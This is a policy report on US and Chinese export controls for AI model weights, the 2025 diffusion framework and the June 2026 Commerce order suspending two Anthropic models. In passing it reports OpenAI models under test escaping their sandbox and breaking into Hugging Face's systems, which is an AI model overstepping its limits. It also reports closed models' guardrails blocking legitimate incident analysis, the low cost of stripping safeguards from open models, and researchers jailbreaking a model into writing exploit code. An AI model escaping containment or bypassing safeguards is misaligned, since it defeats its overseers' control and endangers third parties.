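# Export controls on AI model weights and the future of open frontier releases

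## What are open weights, and how do export controls work?

An export control is a law that requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to civilian products with military uses. In 2022 the United States began applying them to the most advanced AI chips, and the US and Chinese governments have since written rules for trained AI models as well.

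Those rules pose a problem for developers who put their models on the internet for anyone to download. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to restrict this practice, and he suspected that the run of highly capable free releases was nearing its end. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that by October China's commerce ministry had proposed requiring approval before frontier models are shared internationally, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology. Whether Uren is right depends a good deal on what a developer physically publishes.

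### What a downloader gets

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with a huge set of stored numbers to predict what text comes next. The stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them, over trillions of words, until the predictions become good. The program that does the arithmetic is fairly short and generic, and almost all the expense of building a model goes into producing its weights.

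With a closed-weight model, the weights file stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send in text and get text back, and the developer can watch for abuse, cancel an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and gives a few lines of code for loading the model. At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a desktop hard drive.

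Running such a model takes much more hardware than storing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, downloaded the weights of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran them on cloud servers with Nvidia's data-centre chips. Because CAISI never used Z.ai's own service, Z.ai played no part in the tests and could not have stopped them.

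Private use of this kind has advantages. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Uren, it then used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days and kept its sensitive data in-house.

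Anyone who downloads the model can also change it. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can adapt it to a company's documents or a rare language. The same access lets someone undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

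Someone who downloads a model's weights usually can't rebuild the model from scratch, because the developer doesn't release the training data and often withholds much of the training code, so "open-weight" is a better term than "open-source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

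Publication is also permanent, because a developer can delete the download page but not the copies, and anyone who holds a copy can post it again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The House Homeland Security Committee compares them to telecoms equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. That equipment has a physical location, whereas people can rename a model, modify it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee has a policy agenda, since it wants American alternatives to Chinese models, but on this point it repeats what technical bodies have found.

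Nor do a developer's own terms of use offer much of a brake. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues note allegations that people in China put the models to military purposes anyway. (That kind of licence is a contract between developer and user. An export licence is a permit from a government. The two have nothing to do with each other, though a single release can involve both.)

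### How an export control works

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for controls on civilian products with military uses. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the Act assigns these controls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

An American firm that wants to sell advanced AI chips overseas first checks them against the Commerce Control List, which sorts controlled items under codes called export control classification numbers. The code for the most advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. In other entries, a D in place of the A stands for software and an E for technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

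Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the firm then checks whether exports to the destination country need a licence for those reasons. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports of American items need a licence even when exports to their country do not, and it restricts certain end uses, such as work on missiles. Cremean points out that these controls on users and uses can apply to an American product that is not on the Commerce Control List.

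If the firm needs a licence, it applies to BIS and states what it is sending, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it. Officials from BIS and other departments then judge the application under a review policy set out in advance in the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to approve, which in practice is often close to a ban. Case-by-case review falls between the two. A licence may carry conditions, such as barring the buyer from reselling the goods.

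A firm that exports without a required licence faces civil fines of $300,000 per violation (which the government raises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar the firm from exporting at all, which may be the worst penalty for a technology company.

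Under the EAR, an electronic transmission out of the country is an export, so emailing a controlled design to an office in Singapore is legally much like mailing it there. By contrast, a foreign customer who types questions into a closed model receives text, and the weights stay where they were.

The rules also apply within the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa could therefore need a licence to handle a controlled file that a colleague with American citizenship or a green card may open freely. For an AI laboratory with an international staff, a control on weights would restrict which employees could handle them, even before the laboratory supplied them to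 foreign customers.

### Why a public download does not fit

Export licensing depends on the exporter knowing who will receive the item. The license application has spaces for the recipient, the country and the intended use. A developer that publishes weights can't fill in any of these, because the upload makes the file available in every country at once, to people the developer doesn't know, for uses they may not have thought of yet.

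A developer could try to screen downloaders by blocking internet addresses from certain countries, or by requiring people to give a name and accept terms first. Neither measure works for long, because people can disguise their location or give a false name, and one approved downloader can repost the file elsewhere without these checks.

A licence requirement for exporting chips to one country doesn't restrict sales to others. But a developer that may not send model weights to one country can't safely post them anywhere, so the same requirement becomes a ban on publication unless the government exempts published material or gives permission that covers everyone. Governments have allowed for this in their rules and proposals. American export rules mostly leave published information and software alone, the US framework of January 2025 controlled only the weights of closed models, and the Chinese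 draft includes automatic approvals.

### Measuring a model by its training compute

A control list also has to describe the items it covers in measurable terms. For chips, the measure can be processing speed. For AI models, the American framework and the Chinese draft both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

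There is a standard rule of thumb for estimating it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token that passes through the model, each parameter in use takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token.

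The word "active" matters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. Take GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. Michael Kerkhoff, founder of the company Context Studios, gives its size on the company's blog as 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. Assume, for illustration, 30 trillion training tokens. Then:

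6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24

That is about one fourteenth of the threshold. To reach 10^26 with the same number of active parameters, Z.ai would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens. Using all 744 billion parameters in the formula by mistake would give 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

Outsiders can work out a published model's parameter count from its files, but not the number of training tokens, so a regulator would depend on the developer for that figure. Applying the formula only to the base model's training would also miss later improvements. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, states that the two share the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills. The company reports a 50% improvement on its in-house coding test and more than double the earlier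 score on tests of exploiting software flaws, yet both versions would get the same number. A rule could also count the compute used in post-training, but that stage involves a lot of trial and error by the model and is harder to estimate from outside.

### Who publishes the strongest open models

In late 2026, the main developers of open-weight models are mostly Chinese companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest open model by parameter count, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. Shortly before the weights came out, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model also scored above recent models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi on an index that combines many benchmarks. The other main Chinese developers are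 Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and MiniMax.

In the United States, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, Google publishes the Gemma models, and OpenAI released open weights in August 2025. Mozilla noted in September 2026 that a major US laboratory had just returned to open releases. But the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that the country lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance.

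The best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skill, according to the newest official estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first gave that range in July 2026, when GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from the previous November and February. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the four-to-seven-month estimate had "broadly held". Moonshot's model, released in October, with its weights following in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

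Cyber skill is only one ability, and the official comparisons of general capability are older. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. So four to seven months may understate how far open models trail in general capability, though probably not by much.

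### What a control could do to a release

If one of these companies had a finished model and a date for publishing the weights when a new licence requirement took effect, it might drop the release and sell access through its own servers instead. It might also publish later, publish a smaller model that stays under the threshold, or arrange for the release to come from a country without such a rule. Or it might go ahead as planned, because the rule exempts published weights, the licence is granted automatically, or nobody enforces the requirement.

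Which of these happens depends partly on which country makes the rule. A Chinese licence requirement would apply directly to the companies that now make the strongest open releases. An American one would apply first to American developers, whose open releases are weaker. It might also affect the Chinese companies, because Hugging Face is an American company and the EAR cover items located in the United States regardless of who made them.

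## What did the 2025 US framework control, and why were published weights exempt?

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the United States put AI model weights on its export control list for the first time. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that dealt mostly with chips. BIS wanted to keep the most capable models away from China and other countries of concern. It wrote the chip provisions to make it harder for companies in those countries to train such models, which takes thousands of advanced chips, and the weight control to make it harder for them to copy someone else's weights instead.

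BIS chose to control weights because outsiders can often find or reverse-engineer the other parts of a model, which aren't useful without the weights. BIS also reasoned that if a single copy reached the wrong hands, it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading further. The same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to weights that a developer posts online, but BIS exempted those.

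### Which models needed a licence

The framework added ECCN 4E091 to the computer category of the Commerce Control List. This entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training compute as a proxy for capability because, for a given model design, more compute generally means better performance. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. BIS reasoned that a threshold below 10^26 operations would be ineffective because the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. BIS's examples included building chemical or biological weapons and carrying out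 advanced cyberattacks.

The entry's technical notes explained how to count operations and derived the same rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. Developers had to include fine-tuning and every other later stage of training, so the kind of post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 would have added to a model's total. They could leave out data collection and curation.

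The notes also dealt with a way around the threshold. Suppose a company trains a closed "teacher" model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 to train a second model, mostly on text generated by the teacher. Neither training run reaches 10^26. But if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's own training. The second model's total would then be at least 1.1 × 10^26, and it would need a licence. If the company had used an open-weight teacher of the same size, the total would have been 3 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the text.

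### Where the weights could go

Exporting covered weights to any destination required a licence. How easily a recipient could get the weights depended on where it, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered. The regulation, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, lists eighteen favoured places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

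A licence exception let companies from the listed places receive covered weights without an application, provided they stored them securely. They could do so almost anywhere, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For companies from everywhere else, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. (One passage of BIS's preamble applies that presumption to every application, but another promises a presumption of approval for the listed places, and the regulation's own text fits the second.)

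For countries such as India and Poland, the framework was stricter on weights than on chips. A company there could have bought a limited quantity of advanced chips under a national quota, but an application to send it covered weights would have faced the same presumption of denial as one for a Chinese company.

The control would have mattered most to American developers with servers abroad. BIS thought these developers might need to keep copies of their models overseas to serve foreign customers well, and a server in India can't run a model unless the weights are on it. Foreign customers could still use a closed model through an app or an API, because BIS put no new restrictions on that access.

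According to AGORA's copy of the text, a data centre holding covered weights had to meet the security standards associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a fifteen-minute response time. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

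The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to them. If the whole file could leak through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a 2.8-terabyte file, the approximate size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the threshold is about 180 kilobytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

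BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies from the United States or the other listed places, which reduced the effect inside the laboratories.

### Models trained with American chips abroad

American export controls ordinarily follow goods and information that come from the United States or pass through it. A foreign direct product rule extends them to items made abroad with specified American technology. The framework added one for weights, which applied to closed models above the threshold that were trained outside the United States on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR.

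That would have covered most large training runs abroad, since BIS believed that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips and had found many foreign developers using chips made with American technology. A Chinese company that trained a closed model in Malaysia on Nvidia's best chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Beijing. A French company training in France would also have been subject to the EAR, but it could have relied on the exception for listed places. A developer could not have avoided the rule by fine-tuning the finished model on chips from somewhere else.

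If the Chinese company posted the weights publicly, however, it would no longer need the licence. American law would have restricted its closed models while leaving its open ones free, which gave it a small extra reason to publish. (It is hard to say how BIS would have caught a company moving a file between two of its own offices in Asia.)

BIS relied partly on cloud companies to control models trained inside the United States. The framework added a red flag about training to BIS's compliance guidance, where "red flags" are warning signs that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. Suppose the American subsidiary of a foreign company rents a US data centre to train a covered model. Handing over the weights inside the country is not, on its face, an export, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent. If the parent came from outside the listed places, the cloud company was supposed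 to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one before exporting. A cloud company that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

The rules were stricter for operators that wanted BIS's advance approval to receive large quantities of chips. These operators could not train a covered model in an unlisted country, or for a company from one, without further permission. They could still run models for those companies, and could fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% of the operations in its original training.

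### How open weights were exempt, and what else they exempted

Two notes to ECCN 4E091 dealt with open models. Note 1 excluded the parameters of any model that a developer had published within the meaning of the EAR. The exclusion had no upper limit on training compute, so a developer could have trained a model with 10^27 operations and released it without a licence under the entry. The data-centre conditions also ended with a clause stating that nothing in them should prevent the intentional publication of model weights.

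Note 2 also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a moving threshold, even if they used more than 10^26. The threshold was the estimated number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. The most advanced published model was determined by an average of widely used benchmarks.

In an example with invented numbers, an American company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and can't give the weights to an Indian partner without a licence, which it will probably not get. Another developer then publishes the weights of a very strong model. Officials estimate that matching it with the best published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations. The American company's model is now below the threshold, so the company can send the weights to India without a licence under ECCN 4E091.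 It must still comply with separate controls on particular users and uses, such as the Entity List. A competitor's closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations still needs a licence.

The threshold did not depend on how many operations the open developer actually used. It would be 3 × 10^26 whether the developer needed only 9 × 10^25 because of an unpublished training trick or used 6 × 10^26 because it wasted compute. It would also stay there if someone later published a method that could do the job with half as many operations, because under the note the threshold should not fall with algorithmic improvements. BIS did this to give exporters certainty, but it meant that the threshold could only rise. The published model could come from anywhere, so a Chinese company's release could lift the American control on an American company's weights.

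This test did not match the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of it. BIS wrote that it was exempting closed models less powerful than the best open model because nobody would bother to steal them. But the test in the entry compared the number of operations used in training, not capability. BIS itself believed that closed developers had secret methods for getting more capability from the same compute. A company with such methods could have trained a closed model that was more capable than the best open model but still exempt.

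An exporter could classify its own model using any guidance issued by BIS or any technical opinions issued by the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a ruling. Officials would have had to keep updating an estimate of what it would take to reproduce the best open model, which would be hard to agree on.

The rest of Note 1 concerned companies that take an open model, train it further and keep the result closed. The additional training could come to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or to 25% of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The cross-reference is not a model of clarity, but it most likely means the moving line. (In its preamble BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25. The entry, which is the actual regulation, has 2.5 × 10^25.)

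Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and the moving line is also at 9 × 10^25. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations ends up with a model at 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, but it doesn't need a licence because the addition is within the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25. If it adds 4 × 10^25, it does need one. Ordinary fine-tuning would never have come close to these amounts, since the allowance is more than three times the illustrative figure for all of GLM-5's base training.

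### Why BIS left published weights alone

BIS described the exemption as consistent with its general practice. It also defended the exemption on its merits, relying heavily on the state of open models in January 2025.

No open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS and the agencies it consulted judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less compute and partly because closed developers kept some of their methods secret. An open model might be dangerous in principle, but BIS was less worried about the existing ones than about the best closed models.

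The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considered the benefits of letting anyone use a model. Small research groups could study its safety or work on defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that need expertise the big laboratories lack, and BIS noted that small developers had built many of the leading translation apps on open models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the weights for risks. According to BIS, a closed model offers these opportunities only to its developer, anyone who can negotiate a deal with the developer, and anyone who steals the model.

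BIS presented the exemption as provisional. It wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and "currently", and that it was not imposing controls on open weights "today". It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, and promised that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do "if heightened risks emerge". It did not specify what would count as a heightened risk, who would decide or what the response might be.

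### Did the exemption defeat the control?

It is odd that a rule would forbid windows in a server room in India but let the owner of the weights publish them online. BIS justified the presumption of denial with the hypothetical case of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and can then use the model's full capabilities forever. A public release would give that group the same access with less effort. If the control was meant to keep models above a certain level out of the wrong hands, exempting publication seems to defeat that purpose.

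BIS had a reasonable case for the exemption when it wrote the rule. The models above the threshold all appeared to be closed, and their developers had strong commercial reasons to keep them that way. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to publish it to avoid paperwork. China could realistically get one only through theft or through a transfer to a company or data centre that couldn't protect it, and the control addressed both.

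But that reply held only as long as no open model had passed 10^26 operations, and BIS had not written the entry to handle one that did. Such a model would have remained exempt, and the moving threshold would probably have risen, freeing closed models from control too. The control would therefore have loosened just as BIS's factual argument for the exemption stopped being true. BIS could have amended the rule, but by then the weights would have been public and impossible to recall.

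The weight control makes more sense as a way to buy time. BIS said it aimed for "staged" diffusion, so that officials and developers could understand and prepare for each generation of models before the weights spread around the world. On that view, the threshold was meant to move, because guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download one just as good.

A typical closed model's weights might have needed a licence for about half a year before an open release exempted them, if the moving line had kept pace with capability and open models trailed by the four to seven months that AISI estimated for cyberattack skill. That is only a rough guide, because the line was based on compute, and a developer that used an unusually large amount of compute would have waited longer. Half a year is still useful if defenders spend it fixing the vulnerabilities that a new model can find. But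 the delay would not have kept a capability out of China, especially when Chinese companies were making the open releases.

So the control still served a purpose despite the exemption, but its timing depended on whoever published the strongest open model. BIS could have set the timing itself only by controlling publication.

### How the framework ended

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, and a full year to meet the main data-centre security conditions (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The 120 days ended on May 15, 2025.

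Two days before that, on May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the framework's policies, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

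A press release cannot repeal a regulation, though, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" the rescission, but in the accompanying PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for overturning it.

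Commerce argued that the press release only marked the start of a rulemaking process and told the public how officials meant to use their discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the framework was final and applied to everyone the framework regulated. The order also affected much more than Commerce's internal procedures, because it suspended licensing duties that companies would otherwise have had. Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

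GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. This procedural finding did not require BIS to start enforcing the framework, and BIS did not do so.

The framework formally ended in November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), rescinded the regulations that had implemented it. The rule is mainly about Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. BIS filed it on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS's summary of the rule includes no replacement control on weights.

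The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in the same document that the framework "has never been enforced". For four months companies did not yet have to comply with the weight control, and for the next eighteen months they knew BIS would not enforce it.

This makes the framework poor evidence about how developers respond to export controls on weights. No developer had to choose between applying for a licence, keeping its weights at home, and publishing them to avoid the controls. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when OpenAI made its open release in August 2025, but the entry exempted published models and nobody was enforcing it.

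## What else has Washington done or proposed?

BIS exempted published weights from the 2025 framework and never enforced its control on closed weights. Since 2024, officials and members of Congress have proposed many other measures, some to limit what American developers can publish and others to keep Americans from using Chinese open models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two closed models from the American company Anthropic.

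These measures have different targets, and a measure aimed at one may do nothing about another. Americans could still download Kimi if Commerce put Moonshot on the Entity List, and a congressional ban on Kimi would not stop an American company from publishing its own weights for people in China to use.

### Proposals that would affect publication

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security. The bill defined these systems by what they could do, or what someone could foreseeably modify them to do, such as making it easier to build a biological weapon. That wording would have been a problem for open developers, because anyone with the weights can usually train away a model's refusals. The House Foreign Affairs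 Committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

Two months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report that BIS would cite when it exempted open weights. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and also too little to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on open models, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if the risks became serious. It focused on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to that already posed by closed models and other existing tools. The weakness of this approach is that evidence of a model's risks may emerge only after its release.

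In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would ban exporting AI models to China and importing them from it, including open models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. The export ban would effectively prohibit American developers from publishing open models, and the import ban would affect Americans who use DeepSeek or Qwen. Congress has not passed the bill.

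The Trump administration took nearly the opposite position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan presents open models as a way to make American technology the standard that businesses and researchers around the world build on. It lets developers choose between open and closed releases and calls on the government to support open models, for instance by helping start-ups and academics get computing power.

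Congress returned to the subject in 2026, mostly with safety bills. These are not export controls, but a rule about releasing a model can restrict publication just as effectively.

The FRONTIER Act clearly covers open weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights makes a model available in all these ways. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment big enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk. So a company that offered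 a model through an API in March and wanted to publish its weights in September would have to consider the risks again.

The definitions and transparency duties don't forbid the upload, though. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The plan would have to explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model and cover the security of "nonpublic" weights. That word leaves room for developers to make weights public.

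The threshold is again 10^26 operations, including later training. GLM-5's base training falls far below that on the illustrative figures given earlier, so the bill could leave out some of the strongest open models.

On one point the bill reverses the logic of the 2025 framework, under which a strong open release could free closed models from control. The bill would let developers leave out the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other sources are foundation models. A developer couldn't leave out the risk from a dangerous answer just because Kimi already gives the same one.

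Two later bills are less clear about how they would treat open weights. One is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. It would include safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which doesn't mention open weights. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. That might worry open developers more than closed ones, because open developers can't monitor the machines on which strangers run their models. Much would depend on how the final text treats modified copies.

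Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If "release" includes putting the weights online, the bill would come close to requiring a licence to publish, even if no foreigner downloaded them.

Other proposals would give the government power to stop a model. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. By then the Commerce Department had switched off two models without any new law.

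### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for AI companies to work with the government on the release of frontier models. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including separate programs called classifiers that check conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defence against cyberattacks.

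Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic could no longer give foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg News, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

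Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He doesn't seem to have explained why this particular weakness made that likely. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would, if applied to everyone, halt new releases across the industry. (Anthropic did support giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through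 a transparent process set out in statute.)

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented and noted that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued.

On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. One was whether other public models, including unrestricted open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic's own tests suggested that they did. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

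Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he allowed more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

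On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. Mayer Brown gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step towards wider availability. This may not have involved a licence requirement, since OpenAI might have complied without one after seeing its main competitor lose two models.

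Lutnick's third letter, on June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

To get there, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research.

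Commerce had no published standard for restricting models or lifting restrictions. It restricted two models by letter and lifted the restrictions after daily negotiations. The House members had asked what criteria a developer would need to meet to have a restriction lifted. For Anthropic, the criteria seem to have been a better classifier and a closer relationship with the government.

### Could Commerce have recalled an open model?

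Anthropic could obey the June 12 letter quickly because its customers used Fable 5 through hosted services. If the company had instead published the weights on June 9, people in many countries would have had copies by the time the letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have disabled them. A licence requirement might have stopped it from uploading the weights again, but that would have made little difference by then.

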